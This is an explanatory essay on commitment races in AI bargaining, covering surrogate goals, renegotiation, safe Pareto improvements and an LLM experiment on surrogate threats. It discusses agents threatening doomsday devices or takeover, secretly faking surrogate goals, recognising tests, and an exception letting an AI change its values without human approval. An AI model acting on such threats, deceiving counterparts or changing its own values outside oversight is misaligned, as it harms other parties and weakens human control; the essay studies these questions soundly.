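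Developers could exploit this by claiming that their stubborn models were accidents. The commenter anticipates a similar tactic and argues that if most rocks turn out to be disguised attempts at exploitation, others will suspect all rocks and refuse them, and the disguise will stop working. This protects people only to the extent that companies change their behaviour when they expect refusals, and it is uncertain whether even the much cleverer agents in the post would do so.

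A race could also lead developers to make bad commitments without noticing. DiGiovanni worries that people may make poor decisions about commitment races and lock those decisions into early AI systems. He gives the example of training a system to follow a fair policy, with no other safeguards. If two developers did this with different standards of fairness, like those of Kokotajlo's two AIs, their models could clash even though both developers had tried to be fair.

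DiGiovanni doesn't think it's safe to leave the problem to the AI systems themselves, because an agent can be good at solving problems on its own, or even at collective action, without being good at commitment races. Systems that do what their developers intend can also reach bad outcomes by following their incentives. If he is right, a developer's early choices matter even if later models are more capable than the people who made them.

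### Reasons to think developers would race less

Companies have ways out of a race that two unfamiliar agents may lack. A few large developers train most of the leading models. They know who their competitors are, can talk to each other before training, and can sign contracts that courts will enforce.

Suppose two developers agree to train only models that yield, so that each side gets 50. Either could gain 10 per bargain by secretly training its model to insist. If the other discovers this after D months and the cheat earns only 40 a month from then on, cheating pays only if

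60(1 − e^(−rD)) + 40e^(−rD) > 50

At a discount rate of 5% a month, D has to be more than about 14 months. The agreement therefore holds without a court to enforce it if each developer can detect cheating and retrain in response within that time. The ability to retrain weakens commitments, but it also makes this kind of agreement easier to keep. If nobody could change a model after release, a developer that discovered cheating could not respond.

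Such agreements risk harming others. When two firms sell competing products, milder agents can lead to higher prices, as in the earlier example. An agreement between AI companies on how hard their agents bargain could therefore amount to collusion against customers, and competition authorities might object. A regulator could instead set common rules, such as a ban on agents that ignore everything the other side says.

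Rules that only require disclosure could make matters worse. If developers have to publish their models' bargaining dispositions but cannot easily change them, the rule replaces chance clashes with a race among developers to commit first. Disclosure is safer when developers can also retrain their models.

Agents might also make their own agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* cites economists' speculation that AI agents could greatly reduce the cost of reaching agreements. If agents can sign binding contracts during a negotiation, developers have less need to build in commitments beforehand. Contracts help most when the parties trade several things they value differently, because both can then gain. In the 60–40 game, a contract can prevent the clash, but the agents still have to settle who gets the extra 20.

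Waiting is harder to assess. The 2025 post argues that agents are under little time pressure to commit, because an agent can think for as long as it likes if it doesn't look at the other side's commitment first. Its author was 75% confident that this could work, but three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew the claim that not simulating the other side before committing was enough. Developers would find the advice difficult to follow anyway, because a company can hardly avoid hearing that a competitor has released a model, and its customers will soon discover how that model bargains.

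A developer can still wait safely if it expects the rival's commitment to be temporary. While waiting, it could have its agents ask a person before accepting or rejecting an unusual demand. DiGiovanni suggests a similar minimum precaution of instructing AI systems to be careful with difficult problems of this kind when they may have to decide without consulting anyone.

### Developers who are not choosing, and rivals who can predict

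The race may also neither move to developers nor end. A developer that doesn't think about how its model bargains isn't racing, even if its model turns out to be stubborn. OpenAI's recent notes describe changes to tone, length, flattery and web search. According to the summary that Releasebot reproduces, OpenAI's revised Model Spec of October 2026 is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The summary doesn't mention bargaining. This is weak evidence about what OpenAI intends, because companies don't have to announce everything they train for.

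If bargaining behaviour is mostly accidental, current models are closer to the case of chance clashes than to a race. Few models insist often enough for clashes to be common, and their users are more at risk from a rival that has noticed how readily the models yield. This could change quickly if even one developer found that it was gaining customers because its model held out.

The race might then start before anyone trained a model, because in Kokotajlo's account what each side has learned matters, not the date. Suppose A's developer plans to train a stubborn model in March and release it in June. B's developer infers this in January from A's published plans and earlier models. If B's developer adapts by training a model that yields, A's side has won two months before A's developer starts training.

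B's developer could instead release a stubborn model in February, hoping that A's developer will see it and change its plan. This works only if A's developer is willing to adapt. If it is known to carry out its plans regardless, the release leads to a clash. The outcome now depends on the developers' own dispositions, which training didn't fix. A company that always adapts to its competitors is as exploitable as an agent that does, and one that never adapts can end up in a fight it could have avoided.

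Prediction will rarely be that good. A developer may not know how its own model will bargain until it has tested the finished version, and a rival will usually know even less. But the same uncertainty makes it harder for a developer to produce a commitment on purpose, which weakens the original claim as well as this objection.

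## Training conditional responses and surrogate goals instead of fixed demands

A developer that trains its model to insist on 60 gains only if rivals yield, so every rival would like to train its own model that way first. Other dispositions might protect a model's users without giving rivals that reason to hurry. A developer could train the model to respond to its rival's disposition, to limit the damage after a clash, or to treat a harmless threat as seriously as a harmful one.

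### Responses that depend on the rival's

Suppose a developer trains model A to yield to any rival that yields or follows the same rule, and to insist one time in five against a rival that always insists. A rival that always insists gets 60 when A yields and nothing when A insists, for an average of 60 × 0.8, or 48. A rival that yields gets 50, so the rival's developer has no reason to train it to always insist. This holds as long as A insists more than one time in six. A gains nothing at the expense of a rival that yields or follows the same rule, because both sides then get 50.

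Under this rule, which is reconstructed here from the payoffs, A averages 32 against a stubborn rival, although it could get 40 by always yielding. A competitor might therefore release a stubborn model early, hoping that A's developer will give up the rule to gain the other 8. The rule removes the incentive to race only if competitors expect A's developer to keep it despite this loss. A also has to recognise a stubborn rival when it meets one.

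In games without an obvious even split, two models with rules like this can have different standards for a fair demand, as Kokotajlo's two AIs did. Each model then sometimes refuses the other's demand as too high. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk favours methods that work without any agreement about fairness.

### Renegotiation after a clash

One such method, renegotiation, keeps each side's demand the same and changes only what happens if the demands are incompatible. An agent that renegotiates follows an ordinary bargaining plan against any rival that doesn't, and makes the same demand of a rival that does. If two renegotiating agents make demands that clash, each proposes one or more outcomes that are better for both than fighting, and they take one that both proposed.

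In the agenda's example, two agents, A and B, are negotiating over which values to give a more powerful successor. A demands a 50% share of the successor's values whatever happens. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device. If both agents renegotiate, they start with the same demands, but after the refusal each proposes that they both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The proposals match, so they fight without the device and avoid the worst outcome without either conceding anything.

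The fallback could be milder than a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests simulating a war and honouring the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two parties who would otherwise fight over territory but instead accept a lottery, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

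In the 60–40 game, two models that both insist could fall back on taking 40 each and throwing away the remaining 20. Suppose each model insists one time in five, so they clash in 4% of bargains. The fallback raises each side's average from 48 to 49.6, as long as neither developer responds by making its model insist more often.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others will threaten something the principal doesn't care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann first published it the following year in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which compares the added goal to a honeypot.

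Suppose Alice wants Bob to leave a local market, and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he does. Bob tells his AI agent to object to Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it objects to the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work and would cost her the same, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

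In the earlier threat game, giving in loses the target 4 and gains the threatener 4, while refusing loses the target 10 and the threatener 1. If the target refuses half the time, it loses 7 on average and the threatener gains 1.5. With a surrogate goal, the threatener still gains 1.5 on average, but the target's principal loses only 2, because a refusal no longer harms the principal. A rival has no reason to rush into a commitment in response, since the surrogate goal doesn't make it worse off.

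The agent must keep treating the harmless outcome as a loss of 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the principal's real losses would destroy this disposition, because the principal loses 0 if the agent refuses a surrogate threat and 4 if it gives in. The model would learn to refuse surrogate threats, and threateners would return to harmful ones. A developer who wants a surrogate goal therefore has to score the model as though the burnt money had hurt someone.

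If the agent responds identically to both kinds of threat, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The developer could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, or choose a surrogate threat that costs Alice less to carry out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) examines the drawback of the cheaper threat, which is that it strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. Let T be the target's loss if the threatener carries out the threat, C the threatener's cost, and α the credibility of the threat, from 0 to 1. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the target pays the threatener

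R = α(T − C)/2

With T = 10, C = 1 and α = 0.5, the payment is 2.25. Halving the threatener's cost raises the payment to about 2.38, a small increase in exchange for moving the threat to something harmless. But the developer may not know how large an incentive to offer. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each target is to the threatener.

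### An experiment with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they respond to ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which a sensible agent should ignore.

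The researchers first had to get the models to respond to threats in varied and sensible ways. Some models seemed never to give in. This would have made the test trivial, because a model that refuses everything already treats both kinds of threat alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers changed both habits by rewriting the prompt, so new instructions were enough to undo at least some of the refusals that training had produced.

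They then compared three ways of giving a model a surrogate goal:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals, asks the model to adopt one, and gives examples of how to recognise a surrogate threat.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers collected a model's answers to ordinary threats and trained the model to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** Software around the model first asks it whether the message contains a surrogate threat. If so, the software opens a fresh conversation and asks the model to translate the threat into an ordinary one. In another fresh conversation, the model responds to the translation.

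The steps take place in separate conversations because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. The last conversation contains only what looks like an ordinary threat. If the model detected and translated the threat correctly in the earlier steps, each possible response is as likely as it would normally be.

The researchers sampled each model's decision 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They measured the average squared difference between the two rates, so a score of 0.001 would mean a gap of about three percentage points. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method came a close second, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested.

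A surrogate goal should leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. For instance, an agent that cares about burning money only because of threats shouldn't campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning and nobody had made a threat.

| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change in behaviour where there was no threat | Scores on knowledge, maths and coding tests |
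|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | Poor | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | Large falls for some models |
| **Fine-tuning** | Closest | About 9% | Little or no change |
| **Three-step scaffolding** | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model | Little or no change |

Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while prompting altered them. Neither method made the models generally more likely to give in to pointless threats. The other effects of prompting varied by model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did much worse on the tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. But GPT-4 refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with various statements about goals and attitudes.

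Scaffolding had the fewest side effects because the software passes a message to the unmodified model whenever it detects no surrogate threat. A developer therefore doesn't have to put a bargaining disposition into a model's weights. A deployer could add the software to someone else's model and keep using the software with the model's next version. The deployer could also switch the software off without telling anyone, so a rival who had inspected the weights would still not know how the agent would respond.

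The fine-tuning results come from GPT-3.5, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing in each version. GPT-3.5 refused so many requests to translate threats that the plain three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, so the comparison between fine-tuning and scaffolding is partly a comparison between different models. The main lesson for current models is probably that training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

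No real threatener took part, so the experiment did not show that anyone would switch to the harmless threat. The agent could also only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if a target has more options, such as running its own advertisements, there may be no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money. They suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

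### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022, imagining principals who send delegates to play a game and cannot even assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) presents the problem as one in which a friend of two players chooses which of two games they will play tomorrow. The friend may be able to tell that one game is better for both players without predicting how either game will turn out.

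*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) demonstrates this with a version of Chicken. The players agree to play a substitute game and commit to real actions and payments that depend on its outcome.

| | Original game | Substitute game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
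| **Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from Player 2 conceding, which he would never normally do and which leaves Player 1 with 8 and him with nothing. If Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves in the substitute game, Player 2 concedes in the real one and Player 1 transfers 3 to him, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both dare in the substitute game, they randomise between crashing and swerving in the real one, with a 5/12 chance of a crash.

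Every payoff in the substitute game is half the original payoff, plus 2.5. The two games therefore present the same strategic problem, and the players should approach both the same way. If Player 1 expected to win the original by daring, he can expect to win the substitute too. Each outcome of the substitute is at least as good for both players as the matching outcome of the original, so they can agree to switch even if they disagree about who would have won.

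This reasoning assumes that agents play strategically identical games the same way. Language models may not, since even changing the layout altered Llama's attitude to risk in Buchanan and Foster's tests. A developer could train for consistency, as Oesterheld and colleagues did with threats, but would have to test for it in each kind of bargain.

The 60–40 game has no improvement of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a two-player game cannot have one when two or more different pairs of payoffs are already efficient, even if the players can also destroy some of their winnings. In the 60–40 game, every outcome except the clash is efficient. A rescaling that leaves 50 and 60 unchanged must also leave 0 unchanged, so it cannot make the clash less bad. Payments between the players don't help either, because the total is already 100. Their other proposal, selling an outsider a contract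 whose value depends on the outcome, works in almost any game where the total payoff varies, including this one.

Renegotiation softens the clash, but it also changes the incentives. If insisting on 60 can no longer lead to a payoff of zero, it becomes more attractive, so a developer may train a different disposition than it would have chosen before.

### When each side prefers to renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when agents would choose to renegotiate for their own benefit. In their model, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Each player does what looks best given its beliefs, which may be wrong. In one example, two players must agree on one of three slots for a meeting. The first player values a meeting in slot 1 at 3 and in either other slot at 1. The second values slot 2 at 3 and the others at 1. If they name different slots, both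 get nothing.

Each player may submit a program that always demands its owner's favourite slot, thinking the other will probably give way. If both do this, no meeting takes place. Programs that renegotiate could instead move to slot 3 after a mismatch. Neither player likes that slot best, but both prefer it to not meeting.

The paper proves that a player loses nothing by switching to a program that renegotiates, if the player is certain that others won't treat the program worse for being willing to renegotiate. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, or proposes something different, the program falls back on its original plan. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well as they would have otherwise.

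However, the players may insist on different improvements. After a clash in the 60–40 game, A might propose a 60–40 split in its own favour and B might propose the reverse, which reproduces the original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this as the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each side submits a list of acceptable outcomes instead of a single proposal.

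In the 60–40 game, A adds to its list every outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40. B adds every outcome that gives A exactly 40 and B at least 40. The only added outcome on both lists gives each side 40. Forty is the least that either side receives in any efficient outcome, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions, players always prefer programs that guarantee them at least that much. A can safely add these outcomes because they give B no more than B would have got by yielding. Each side's list has to depend on the other side's program, since an outcome that helps against one rival could replace a better outcome against another.

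The solution is partial because it guarantees each player 40, not 50. The paper also shows that players may get no more than this minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

The players in this model choose their programs independently, whereas developers release AI systems at different times and can react to each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous choice, but says it still needs to check this. It also wants to revise the method of matching lists, which currently offers the fallback even to rivals that renegotiate more aggressively, so they have little to lose by doing so. Offering the fallback only to rivals that show restraint would probably solve this.

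The belief that nobody will punish renegotiation may also be wrong. A rival that bargains harder against agents willing to renegotiate should lose the fallback, which removes the reason to bargain harder. But this depends on each side responding to detailed information about the other. A rival that checks only whether an agent renegotiates at all, and treats every agent that does as soft, could make larger demands of them.

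Finally, each program in the model can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. Rivals can't read this from a neural network's weights as they could from a short program. They could approximate it by testing the network with and without a counterpart willing to renegotiate, and comparing its demands.

### Why a fallback can raise demands

A developer that expects a mild outcome after a clash may train its model to demand more, just as a driver with good insurance may drive less carefully. The table shows what happens in the 60–40 game when each side receives a fallback amount after a clash. The last two columns assume that both sides adjust to the fallback and behave alike.

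| Fallback for each side | Average if each still insists one time in five | How often each insists after adjusting | Average after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 48 | 20% | 48 |
| **20** | 48.8 | 33% | 46.7 |
| **40** | 49.6 | 100% | 40 |

With a fallback of 40, yielding to a stubborn rival is no better than clashing with it, so both sides insist and waste 20 in every bargain. A change meant to make conflict less harmful has left them 8 points worse off. The change was safe only if they kept the same demands.

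The Center on Long-Term Risk has two working definitions of what an agent must do to reassure its counterpart about this. Participation independence means that the agent makes the same demand it would have made if the counterpart had refused to take part in the improvement. Foreknowledge independence means that the agent makes the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse.

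An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. In the agenda's example, the agent demands 60% whether or not the counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't. A developer that expects most rivals to accept a fallback could easily produce such an agent by training its model to insist on 60%. Once released, the model would insist on 60% against everyone, including rivals that never agreed to a fallback.

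Rivals can check the first condition on the finished model by varying what they tell it about the counterpart. No test of the model can check the second, because that depends on what the developer would have trained if it had expected something else. Rivals would instead need evidence about the developer's decisions, such as records showing that it fixed the model's demands before it considered a fallback. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary. The Center says the precise argument for it is unclear, though the condition would at least ensure that adopting an improvement didn't lead to more conflict with rivals that refuse to take part.

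### Adopting a surrogate goal first

It may be safer to give an agent a surrogate goal before settling its demands. If the agent already cares about the surrogate goal when it decides how hard to bargain, it has something to lose from refusing a threat, so it will not demand more than it otherwise would have. If someone sets the demands first, knowing that later threats will target something harmless, they can set them recklessly. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports the view that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

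Training a surrogate goal into a model first is hard, because pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning give the model bargaining habits long before anyone considers such a goal. The developer also makes many other decisions along the way. Oesterheld worries about a person who plans to use surrogate goals in twenty years and meanwhile makes many decisions differently because of that plan. A developer could wait until last to settle how tough its model should be, and let a version that already has the surrogate goal decide how to answer threats.

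This creates some time pressure, but only because a developer's own later decisions could ruin the option of adopting a surrogate goal. Unlike in a commitment race, moving early doesn't force others to accept less.

### How developers could shut the option out

Developers may rule out safe Pareto improvements without knowing about them. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, a company worried about misaligned AI forbids its system to change its values without human approval. A war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve a change. The surviving system can't adopt a surrogate goal, even if that would prevent further disaster. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any human.

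The Center expects such an exception to add very little risk of misalignment. That depends on how well the system can tell a genuine surrogate goal from another change of values, and the Center reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these concepts. A developer could avoid the problem by training the system to have the surrogate goal before release, while people can still inspect it.

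A fixed demand can prevent renegotiation. Training a model to ignore all of a rival's claims about commitments protects it from bluffing, but it may then also ignore a genuine offer to renegotiate. The developer could instead train it to ignore such claims when setting its demand and consider them only after their demands clash.

The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but it worries that these AIs or their developers might make crude commitments before thinking about the alternatives. It proposes low-effort precautions, such as including good explanations of the idea in training data. It also warns that a badly designed precaution could delay commitments that would have made these improvements possible.

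### Whether a rival would believe it

A principal with a surrogate goal has a reason to cheat. If its agent secretly ignores threats against that goal, the principal loses nothing when someone carries them out. A threatener who suspects this will go back to threatening something the principal cares about.

Suppose the target in the threat game gives in to half of all ordinary threats. The threatener is 90% sure that the target treats surrogate threats the same way, but if the surrogate goal is fake, the target always refuses them. An ordinary threat earns the threatener 1.5 on average. A surrogate threat succeeds 45% of the time, so it is equally attractive only if the threatener loses about 0.55 instead of 1 by carrying it out. If the threatener is only 75% sure, it would have to lose nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends this kind of compensation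 when a surrogate goal isn't fully credible, but it can't make up for serious distrust.

Testing can reduce the doubt. If a model gives in about half the time, a rival would need about 770 trials with each kind of threat to estimate the difference between the two rates to within five percentage points. But the model might recognise the tests, and the deployer might later change the prompt or remove the scaffolding. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the other side can verify after the event. Such commitments could suit AI agents whose deployers will release records after a bargain but won't reveal their prompts beforehand.

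A surrogate goal may be easier to verify than a promise about demands. If a developer gives a model the goal and lets it do all the bargaining, a rival might only have to confirm that the model's goals changed, without having to work out what the model would have demanded otherwise. The Center hopes to find out whether this works, but at present no one can reliably confirm a language model's goals by inspecting its weights.

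### The justification gap

Oesterheld himself has raised a more basic objection, describing a gap in the theoretical justification for safe Pareto improvements. Showing that a surrogate goal is better than a particular default strategy doesn't show that it is better than every other strategy. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains, the original theory assumes that the delegates would otherwise have played the real game, but the principals might have had better options.

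In the threat game, a target that refuses half of all threats loses 7 on average, and a surrogate goal reduces this to 2. But a target known to refuse more than four in five threats is never threatened, so it loses nothing. A developer choosing a disposition from scratch could reasonably ask why it shouldn't train the model to refuse.

In reply, DiGiovanni and colleagues try to use renegotiation to improve on any strategy the parties might have chosen. A fallback can then be added to a tough program as easily as to a mild one, and the players don't have to agree on a default.

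Oesterheld discusses another reply, in which the developer adopts the surrogate goal first and only then decides how often the model should refuse. If a model that always refuses meets a threatener who doesn't know its policy, its principal loses 10 without a surrogate goal and nothing with one, provided that the threatener targets the surrogate. Refusal and surrogate goals can therefore work together. But the developer must still choose the refusal rate as though the principal would lose 10 from each refused threat, even though the developer now expects most of them to cause no loss. If it makes the model refuse more often because of this, threateners are worse off than before and have a reason to ignore the surrogate goal.
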